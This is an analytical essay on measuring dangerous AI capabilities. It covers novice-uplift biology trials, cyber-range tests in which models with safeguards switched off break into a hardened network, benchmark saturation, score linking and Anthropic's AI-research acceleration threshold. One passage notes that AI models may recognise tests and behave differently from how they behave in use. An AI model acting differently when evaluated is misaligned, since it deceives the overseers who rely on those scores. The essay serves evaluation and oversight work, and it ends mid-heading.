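Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without the developers' safety classifiers.

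For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that used harmless substitutes and together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
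| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no significant difference on the main outcome, but this is weak evidence of no uplift. The interval for the core tasks is so wide that the AI model could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. The estimate for a typical task is more precise because it pools all the tasks, but the researchers decided on that analysis after seeing the results.

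Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a new trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

A study can use fewer participants if it measures progress through a task instead of only whether people finish. At 21 of the 22 steps within the tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. This suggests that the AI models helped people start and make progress, even if they rarely helped them finish. But completing an early step is further from causing harm, since an attacker who gets only halfway has no weapon.

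Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift the threshold requires. Ho and Berg discuss an earlier, mostly text-based trial for Claude Opus 4 in which Anthropic appeared to set the threshold at five times an internet baseline of 25%. They ask whether this would require a score of 125%. Hong's data would be hard to reconcile with a fivefold effect on a typical laboratory task, but not with a twofold effect.

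### The same generation of models on paper

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on written and computer-based biology tasks, with and without AI models from the same period. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

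In the laboratory trial, AI showed the clearest benefit in cell culture, where it multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.8. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a developer who used novices' gains on written questions to estimate their gains at the bench would probably have greatly overestimated them.

How people use AI may explain part of the gap. On most of the benchmarks, the AI models did better alone than the novices did with AI help. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have closed the gap.

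Zhang and colleagues also found an exception. On a long virology task for which both groups received the key scientific paper, the group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without AI scored 0.582. They suspect that having the paper removed the need for a literature search, which AI would have helped with.

On a reflective reading, the virology test may still measure the AI model's skill well, even if novices fail to turn that skill into results. But if the score is meant to be an index of help to novices, the trial is direct evidence against it, because the index leaves out whether a novice can get a correct answer and act on it.

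### Whether later models would do better

The trial ended in August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Whether the trial's result still applies depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill and a feel for how cells should look, better text from a model would help only a little. If the AI models gave them wrong answers, the next generation of models might fix that problem.

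The transcripts suggest that wrong answers are at least part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the AI models often suggested incorrect materials for one of the core tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on laboratory inexperience as protection in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. The trial's cell culture results support this warning to some extent, since more than half of the novices succeeded at the task without AI, many more than the organisers had expected.

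The reanalysis updates the link between test scores and the quality of advice, but it doesn't show how much uplift better advice would give, measured by how many more people would finish the tasks. No newer randomised laboratory trial with novices seems to be public as of early December 2026.

Better tests of the AI models themselves have appeared since then. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks with raw experimental data, because benchmarks built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the card also covers a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own. This test has no novice participants, so it can't measure uplift. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed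 changes on its biology benchmarks and no distinct jump over earlier models, but the relevant comparison for the trial is with models from mid-2025.

Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory studies at regular intervals, such as every six months. These studies would help, but they may overestimate uplift because the laboratory is already equipped, or underestimate it because a real attacker could have more time and determination than a paid volunteer.

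### Breaking into a simulated network

Cyber testers can get much closer to the outcome, because they can build a network and let an AI model attack it. Such a simulated network is called a cyber range. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, tested three OpenAI models on its hardest range, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

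| AI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy follows many best practices for defence, and its builders did not deliberately add a vulnerability. No AI model had solved the institute's earlier range, a small and weakly defended network, until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

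A question set tests skills one at a time, so someone has to decide how to combine the results. In a range, the structure of the attack determines how the skills combine, because each step depends on the result of the one before. This also makes the outcome very sensitive to small improvements. The earlier range had 32 steps. If an AI model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't retry, it completes the whole attack 0.9³², or 3%, of the time. If it can try each step twice, its success rate rises to 99% per step and 72% overall (assuming independent attempts). The ability to recover from mistakes therefore matters a lot in a range, but separate questions barely test it.

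The published scores are consistent with this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, shows that the average success rate on one set of cyber scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% between the same two models. An index that assumed a linear relationship between scenario scores and break-ins would have missed this jump.

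### What the range says about the Critical rating

The institute says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical in cybersecurity. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the part of OpenAI's definition that covers novel attacks on hardened targets. It is better evidence of the ability to carry out such attacks than a list of exploits, because the models had to find and complete a whole attack.

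Irregular's results on real software and hardware are more relevant to the other route to Critical, which is exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and solved none in the top category. It also solved 20 of 22 isolated tasks at least once, a more generous way of scoring.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all twelve runs, which shows that it can do so reliably. With 95% confidence, its success rate there is above 78%. But all twelve runs were on one network. If Zero Energy were a random draw from the networks OpenAI calls hardened, this success would show with the same confidence only that the model can break into more than 5% of them. The institute's experts have good reasons to think the true share is much higher, but those reasons come from their knowledge of networks,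 not the number of runs.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. Both favoured the attacker. The lack of defenders matters more for noisier attacks. If an attack takes 40 actions that a team might notice, and the team notices each one 1% of the time, the attack stays hidden 67% of the time, but this falls to 13% if the team notices each action 5% of the time. A model could have a perfect record on an unwatched range in either case.

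OpenAI's definition leaves unclear whether a network without defenders counts as a "hardened target". The evidence for Critical is strong if hardening means secure configuration, but if it includes people who respond to alarms, the institute has tested only part of the condition. Even without hiring a team of defenders, the institute could learn something about the rest by counting the actions in each run that would have set off an alarm.

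A successful attack in testing is an imperfect guide to real-world harm. The results do not cover the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has safeguards, and real attackers can look for weaker networks than Zero Energy. But break-ins are common enough to count, so a developer could eventually compare cybersecurity test scores with actual incidents. Biological attacks are too rare for that comparison, and a developer shouldn't want enough of them to make it possible.

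### Estimating weights from outcomes

With outcome data, a developer can estimate an index's weights instead of choosing them. Here is an invented example. Many AI models have taken a knowledge test and a troubleshooting test, which correlate at 0.5. The developer has two possible criteria: experts' ratings of the AI models' written plans, and the success rate of novices who use the models in a laboratory. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, the regression weight for knowledge is

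w_K = (r_K − r_T · r_KT) / (1 − r_KT²)

where r_K and r_T are the two tests' correlations with the criterion and r_KT is their correlation with each other. Swapping K and T gives the weight for troubleshooting.

| Criterion | Correlation with knowledge | Correlation with troubleshooting | Weight of knowledge | Weight of troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of plans | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
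| Novices' success in the laboratory | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

An AI model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on knowledge and average on troubleshooting would score 1.05 on the index built on expert ratings and 0.15 on the one built on laboratory success. A model with the reverse profile would score 0.30 and 0.90. The two indexes rank the models in opposite order, even though they use the same test results.

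The regression also needs many AI models. The standard error of the 0.60 weight is about 0.17 with 30 models, but about 0.6 with five, which is as large as the weight itself. If the two tests correlated at 0.95, as closely related benchmarks might, the errors would be nearly three times as large.

The method isn't feasible in biology for now, because every AI model in the regression would need its own laboratory trial. Participants in Hong's trial could switch between models, so the whole trial yields a single data point. The method is feasible in cybersecurity, where ten runs each for 30 AI models would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The cyber range would have to be moderately difficult, because if every model solved it, or none did, there would be no variation for the regression to explain. Counting completed steps helps distinguish between models. On the institute's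 earlier range, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

### Using arguments where data are missing

Most threshold decisions can't wait for a regression. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, offers an alternative: write out the argument that leads from the test scores to a statement or action, then check how plausible each part is. The argument determines which evidence the tester needs. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) develops the approach, and users of it commonly distinguish four inferences, which work for AI scorecards too:

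| Inference | Biology: the AI model significantly helps novices | Cyber: the AI model can attack hardened networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: the marks are right | Answer keys, and blind assessment of laboratory samples | The AI model either compromises the network or doesn't |
| Generalisation: similar tasks would give similar results | Several question sets and five laboratory tasks | Many runs, but on one network |
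| Extrapolation: the results carry over to real use | One small trial of 2025 models, with expert reasoning about later ones | Expert reasoning about defenders and other networks |
| Decision: the results justify safeguards | A judgement about the costs of each mistake | The same |

For both domains, the scoring evidence is good, but the extrapolation depends heavily on experts. A regression can predict an outcome without explaining it, but only if someone has measured that outcome. Where nobody has measured a link, an argument can cover it, though the argument may be persuasive and wrong. Adding another question set to the biology column would strengthen generalisation, which already has decent support, but not extrapolation.

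The experts' record so far is a reason for caution. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few completions, the trial can't rule out the ratio they predicted, but 27% is well above the plausible values for the AI group, about 2% to 13%. On Zero Energy, AI did better than expected. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

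I think expert reasoning still has some use despite these two misses, because nothing else is available for some of the links. But a developer should ask its experts for a number, such as the share of novices who would succeed with the new AI model, and record it before the next trial or range run. After a few rounds, an auditor would know how far to trust the experts and whether they tend to guess too high or too low.

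## Keeping scores comparable as tests and models change

A developer may keep the same capability threshold for years, but the tests used to assess it stop being useful much sooner. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best AI models all score about the same. The developer then has to introduce harder tests without changing what counts as dangerous.

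If the scorecard is reflective, the old and new tests measure the same underlying capability, so the developer can convert between their scores using results from AI models that took both. If it is formative, the tests define the quantity being measured, so scores from before and after a change of tests describe different things, even if the developer joins the two series so that the graph has no jump.

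### How fast tests saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, and compared it with the gap's standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If S is close to 1, the top five AI models are practically tied. S was at least 0.7 ("high") for 29 of the 60 benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14 of them.

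These counts depend heavily on how the standard error is calculated. It normally shrinks as the number of questions, n, grows, but Akhtar and colleagues replace n with √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the best AI model scores 0.90 on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 0.86. Using √400, or 20, gives a standard error of 0.103 and a high S of 0.86. Using all 400 questions gives a standard error of 0.023 and a low S of 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although the benchmarks' order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are the most saturated than about how many are saturated.

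Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks from the past two years, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, although this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude that secrecy is useless.

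A threshold test can stop being useful even before it stops distinguishing between models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions with images. Better models could score much higher, but 0.58 is already so far above the 0.221 mark that another pass adds no information. Tests with open-ended scores have the same limitation. In one of Anthropic's tests, which measures how much AI models can speed up the training of a language model, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speedup and Claude Mythos Preview 52-fold. The test still separates the two models, but both are far beyond the fourfold mark, so it can't rule out that either has reached the capability threshold.

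### Linking two tests

To link tests, an analyst places AI models and tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's slope. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 0.50. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. The equation is the reflective model with C as the latent variable and a curve in place of the straight line, because scores can't fall below 0 or exceed 1. It comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers.

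Turned round, it gives the distance between an AI model and a test:

C − D = (1/a) · ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0. AI model X has taken both tests, and a newer AI model, Y, has taken only the new test.

1. X scores 0.88 on the old test. Since ln(0.88/0.12) is 1.99, X's capability is about 2.
2. X scores 0.27 on the new test. Since ln(0.27/0.73) is −0.99, X is about 1 below the test's difficulty, which must be about 3.
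3. Y scores 0.50 on the new test, so its capability is 3. On the old test it would have scored about 0.95.

The same arithmetic converts a pass mark from the old test to the new one. A mark of 0.80 on the old test corresponds to a capability of 1.39, and an AI model at that level should score 0.17 on the new test. A developer that kept 0.80 as the pass mark on the new test would raise the capability threshold from 1.39 to 4.39.

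A link through one AI model is unreliable because any peculiarity of X affects the new test's estimated difficulty. If X's developer had trained it on the new test's format and X had scored 0.50, the estimated difficulty would be 2, and so would Y's estimated capability. Training an old model on the format would then make every later model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous because it could hide that a model has crossed the threshold.

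A single linking AI model isn't enough to estimate the new test's slope either. If the slope is 2 rather than 1, the test's difficulty and Y's capability are both 2.5. A second linking AI model with a capability of 1 would help distinguish the two slopes, because it should score 0.12 on the new test if the slope is 1 but only 0.05 if it is 2.

The best AI models for linking an old test to its replacement score near the middle of both, where a small change in score has less effect on estimated capability. An increase from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the estimate by 0.04, while an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it by 0.70. Developers should therefore introduce the replacement while current AI models still miss a fair share of the old questions, because once the old test is nearly saturated, it is too late to link the tests well.

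### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes all such links at once. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their software adjusts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the data equally well. Predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. The analyst therefore has to fix two values to get a single answer. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is instead set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

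Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses Bayesian statistics to give each AI model a range of plausible values. It includes only AI models with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, where the curve is steep enough to be informative. It also shows that two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. An AI model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI would therefore be more precise for a cut-off near 145, while WeirdML would be more informative about AI models further away. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes this trade-off to how much the questions vary in difficulty. A test whose questions are about equally hard is sensitive in a narrow range, while one with more varied questions covers a wide range less precisely.

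An ECI value has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that values can shift slightly when new results come in, even for an AI model whose results haven't changed. A developer that sets a threshold at, say, 155 should therefore name the version of the index and keep its difficulties and slopes fixed. Small shifts matter because progress is fast. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so an error of 3 points equals about eleven weeks of progress.

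Recent tests are the hardest to place. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models do well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. This can inflate the estimated capability of the first AI model that does well. For a safety threshold, that error is at least cautious, but a later refit could move the model back below the threshold without any change in what it can do.

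Too little overlap between datasets can also make scores hard to compare. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with Epoch AI's public data. Few tests and AI models appear in both parts, so Anthropic warns that AECI values aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

### When one number isn't enough

The equation gives each AI model a single capability. Ho and colleagues chose this for simplicity and acknowledge that it isn't literally true. The equation predicts scores well on the whole. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25.

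The exceptions cluster by developer, much like the Claude profile that Epoch AI found in its second component. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Linking scores on a coding test to scores on an image test would therefore give different results depending on which developer's models were used.

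It can be impossible to put two tests on a common scale when test-takers have very different patterns of scores. Suppose that people score 0.95 on a set of puzzles and 0.25 on a science exam, while an AI model scores 0.25 on the puzzles and 0.80 on the exam. With slopes of 1, the exam is 4.0 units harder than the puzzles for people but 2.5 units easier for the AI model, so no single pair of difficulties fits both. Software would still estimate difficulties somewhere in between, which would misjudge both the people and the model. Scorecards that compare models with human experts run this risk whenever they convert a human average from one test to another.

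Epoch AI says specialised AI models may also get low ECI values despite being very capable in their own field. A model specialised in virology could therefore be dangerous even with an unremarkable ECI.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates capability only from the tests of one domain. An AI model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in maths as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a cyber version. These versions can show a sudden jump in one domain, but their scaling makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They therefore can't be used to tell whether cyber ability has grown faster than general ability over several years, which is what an auditor of a cyber threshold would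 most want to know.

Epoch AI describes its index as both formative and reflective. Its *Overview* calls the index a composite metric, while its FAQ compares it to an IQ test that captures a broad underlying capability. The equation is reflective, but the index behaves partly like a composite. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count double. If a single ability explained all the scores, double counting would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't systematically favour any AI model. But the benchmarks measure somewhat different things, so double counting can favour some models. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty about AECI is the selection of benchmarks, and that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down an AI model's strengths.

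### Chaining a formative score

Statistical offices face the formative version of this problem when they update a consumer price index. The index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods, but people gradually stop buying what is in it. The IMF's *Chapter 9. Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends new weights at least every five years. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* describes the result as a chain of fixed-basket indices, which avoids a break in the series when the basket changes.

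To make a link, the office needs the price of both baskets at the same time. Suppose the index stands at 120 when the new basket costs $80, and a year later that basket costs $88. The chained index is then

120 × 88/80 = 132

Chaining preserves the rate of change within each stretch, here 10% over the year, but not the meaning of the level, since no single basket costs 32% more than it did at the start.

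A developer can chain a composite score in the same way, using an AI model that took both sets of tests in place of the shared month. If that model scores 50 on the old composite and 30 on the new one, and a later model scores 36 on the new one, the later model's chained score is 50 × 36/30, or 60. But the developer could instead add the 6-point gain to the old score and get 56. With a cut-off of 58, the later model would be above it by the first method and below it by the second. Ratios make sense for prices because a price of zero means that something is free, but a score of zero only means that a model failed every question on that test, so there is no comparable reason to prefer the ratio for scores.

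The result also depends on the choice of linking model. Another AI model might have scored the same 50 on the old composite but 40 on the new one, because it is good at something the new tests cover. Chaining through it gives the later AI model 50 × 36/40, or 45. If the two sets of tests reflected one ability, the two links should agree apart from noise. For a composite, neither link is wrong, so no amount of data can show which one to use.

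Chained indexes can also drift. Suppose two components both start at 50, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first rises to 80, so the composite rises from 50 to 74, or by 48%. The developer then swaps the weights, which gives a composite of 56. When the first component falls back to 50, the composite also falls to 50, a drop of 10.7%. The chained index ends at 1.48 × 0.893, or 132% of its starting value, although both components are back where they began. Something similar could happen if a developer removed hazardous knowledge from an AI model after changing the scorecard. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found only a little drift in American data from 1999 to 2017. That finding may not apply to scorecards, because a scorecard changes far more between updates when half its tests saturate than a household's basket does.

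A chained score works for graphing progress but is risky as the trigger for a commitment. If a scorecard has separate components, the developer can do better by linking old and new scores within each one. For example, two tests of troubleshooting reflect the same skill, so the ECI equation can convert the old scores to the new scale. The rule that combines troubleshooting with the other steps of an attack then stays the same. If no new test covers the same step as an old component, the developer has changed the threshold and should set the cut-off again from the path to harm. It should also publish the verdicts on one AI model under the old and new scorecards, so that outsiders can see the effect of the change.

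### What breaks measurement invariance

All of these links assume measurement invariance, the condition that the same score means the same ability in different AI models and at different times. In the ECI equation, a test must have the same difficulty and slope for every model. A developer can break this condition unintentionally, usually with the same effect as making the test easier or harder for only some models.

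Training is the most familiar cause. An AI model can improve on a test by practising its format, even if it never sees the questions. If practice lowers a test's difficulty from 3 to 2 for one model with a capability of 2, the model's score rises from 0.27 to 0.50. Anyone who uses the published difficulty of 3 will then estimate the model's capability as 3. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against fixed formats helps explain why older benchmarks are more saturated, though they can't show this from their data. They also cite OpenAI's conclusion that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the relevant code a model saw in training.

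Computation at test time is harder to classify. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting produced 275 million output tokens (short pieces of text) on the company's own index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable AI models, and cost $26.54 per task. If the threshold concerns what an attacker could achieve, and an attacker could afford this, the score should include the extra computation. However, that score isn't directly comparable with the score of last year's AI model on a smaller budget. Testing both AI models on both budgets would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget.

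Tools and settings can also make scores less comparable by accident. Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to a working memory of 200,000 tokens even when they could use a million. It re-ran the affected tests for Claude Opus 4.6 and published the new scores, which didn't alter its earlier decisions. The public data behind ECI have a similar weakness, since many scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different supporting software.

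AI models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated this tendency in its assessment of that model's alignment. Models may recognise tests more often as they improve. The error in capability scores would then grow, and a correction worked out on older models would be too small for newer ones.

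Anthropic's handling of two biology tests shows good practice and its limits. On the RNA task, Anthropic found that two new scoring methods distinguished better between recent AI models. It reported both but kept the original scores for the cut-off, because human participants had worked towards those. It also gave the models a longer version of the task, with reports of earlier attempts to learn from, and didn't compare those results with the results of people who had no such help.

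The software update that reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the virology questions with images barely changed their average score, so keeping the mark at 0.221 is reasonable. But both models scored between 0.55 and 0.59, and those scores are little evidence of whether the two software versions agree near 0.22. A disagreement there would matter for a weaker model close to the mark, but not for Mythos 5.1.

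### Symptoms an auditor can look for

An auditor who has the scores but not the training data can still find some of these failures, most easily when the score on one test rises and the scores on related tests don't. Suppose an AI model's other results put its capability at 3. On three biology tests with difficulties of 2, 3 and 4 and slopes of 1, it should score 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. If it matches the first two scores but gets 0.62 on the third test, that result alone would imply a capability of about 4.5. If the third test has 100 questions, chance can't plausibly explain the gap of 0.35 between the expected and actual scores.

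The gap could mean that the AI model has practised that test, or that it has a real but narrow skill, as Claude models seem to have in coding. New questions that need the same skill in a different format would help to tell these apart. If the advantage disappears on the new questions, it was specific to the original test.

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One test rises, similar tests stay flat | Practice on the test, or a narrow skill | New questions on the same skill in another format |
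| Scores drop on newly written questions of equal difficulty | Leaked answers | Compare questions from before and after the end of training |
| All scores jump when the software changes | Different tools, settings or budget | Re-run an older AI model on the new software |
| The link changes with the AI models used to make it | The tests measure different things | Link separately for each developer's AI models |
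| The top AI models are within the margin of error | Saturation | Add harder questions while the old test still works |

The hardest failure to detect is one that affects every test and every new AI model. If all developers start training on multiple-choice questions in the same year, all multiple-choice scores will rise together and the common scale will show this as a gain in capability. No test will stand out, and re-running old AI models won't reveal the problem because they never had the training. The auditor would need results of another kind, such as success in a simulated network or a laboratory, to see whether the new AI models have also improved at the work itself.

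Old AI models are still the best protection against changes in the tests themselves. A developer can keep a few from different years, preferably with different strengths, and run them on every new test and every new version of the software. If an unchanged model's score moves by more than chance would explain, the instrument has changed. This takes some computing power, and the developer must also preserve the old prompts and tools, because a missing tool would lower scores just as a harder test would.

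## A full case: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Most capability thresholds depend on how high an AI model scores, but one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how fast scores rise from one model to the next. Any fault in the scale therefore directly affects the verdict. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, a day after judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it.

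### Two ways to cross

The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic assesses only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess than fields like robotics or weapons development. The company counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

1. Its AI models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
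2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

The second case requires two things. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of AI models. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling comes largely from automation rather than other factors, such as more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

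The policy combines the two cases by the any-pass rule and the two conditions by the all-must-pass rule, but it does not name a test or formula for "aggregate capabilities". A rate of progress is also a property of a company rather than an AI model, and it depends on the company's staff and computers as well as its AI.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year the company trains with three times as much computing power, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these are worth 3 × 3, or 9, times as much "effective" computing power. Double the rate means two normal years of progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81, times as much. In general,

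rate relative to baseline = ln(growth this year) / ln(growth in a normal year)

Growth of 81-fold is twice the normal rate, because ln 81 / ln 9 = 2. Doubling the 9 gives 18-fold growth, which is only 1.3 times the normal rate.

### From August to November

METR had already criticised Anthropic's February assessment, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the original report inadequate. It complained, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation, which the second case covers. METR also recommended more leading indicators to give earlier signs of progress.

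In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it had less conviction in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

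On 2 November, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for its stock market listing. In it, the company wrote that it might soon meet the threshold but had not found that any current AI model exceeded it (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*).

METR published two documents three days later. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's AI models of 15 July were low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The second document reports on an investigation inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its estimates, which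 appear below with the two from August:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's private August report | Just under 2 |
| One leading indicator in that report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| AECI, METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with AI models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

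METR's baseline is Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

In the system card of 9 November, Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. In the filing of 10 November, it determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future AI models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single AI model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

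The difference still matters because Anthropic calls an AI model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and some of its promises depend on that label. If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and clearly leads its competitors, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Its duty to get external reviews of heavily redacted Risk Reports depends on the same label. A company can meet the threshold through its trend while none of its models has the label, so an auditor should ask Anthropic which duties the November determination triggered.

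### Is 1.9 close enough to 2?

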